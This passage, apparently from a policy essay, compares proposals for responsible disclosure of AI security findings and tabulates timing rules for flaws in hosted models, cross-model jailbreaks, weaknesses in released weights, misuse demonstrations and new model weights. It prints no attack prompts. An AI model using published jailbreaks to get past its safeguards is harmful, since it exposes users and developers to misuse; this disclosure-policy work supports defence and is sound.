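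The proposals of 2025 and 2026 are more practical but narrower. Longpre and colleagues propose setting publication dates for flaws in existing systems, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose the same for jailbreaks. Neither proposal covers new models or demonstrations of misuse. The table below combines the rules that seem to work best for each kind of result.

| Type of result | Who could reduce the harm | Timing rule | What ends the delay |
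|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one company's hosted model | The company, and anyone else who hosts the model | Private warning, then publication by a deadline of 30 to 90 days | Every host has a fix, or the deadline passes |
| Jailbreak that works on several hosted models | Each developer | Warn all of them on the same day, with one deadline | The deadline, for a general account; working prompts stay private until they no longer work |
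| Weakness in downloaded weights that puts users at risk | Hosting companies, product makers and users | A few weeks' private notice, then a public warning with advice | A date set at the start, whether or not a full fix exists |
| Demonstration of misuse | Suppliers of materials, and developers of similar tools | Brief private notice, then a public warning; dangerous outputs only for vetted people | Suppliers can recognise the outputs; if not, review every year or two |
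| Weights of a new model | The developer before release, and defenders with early access | Worst-case tests, then hosted access for defenders | The model is clearly below a risk limit published in advance, and the defenders' head start is over |
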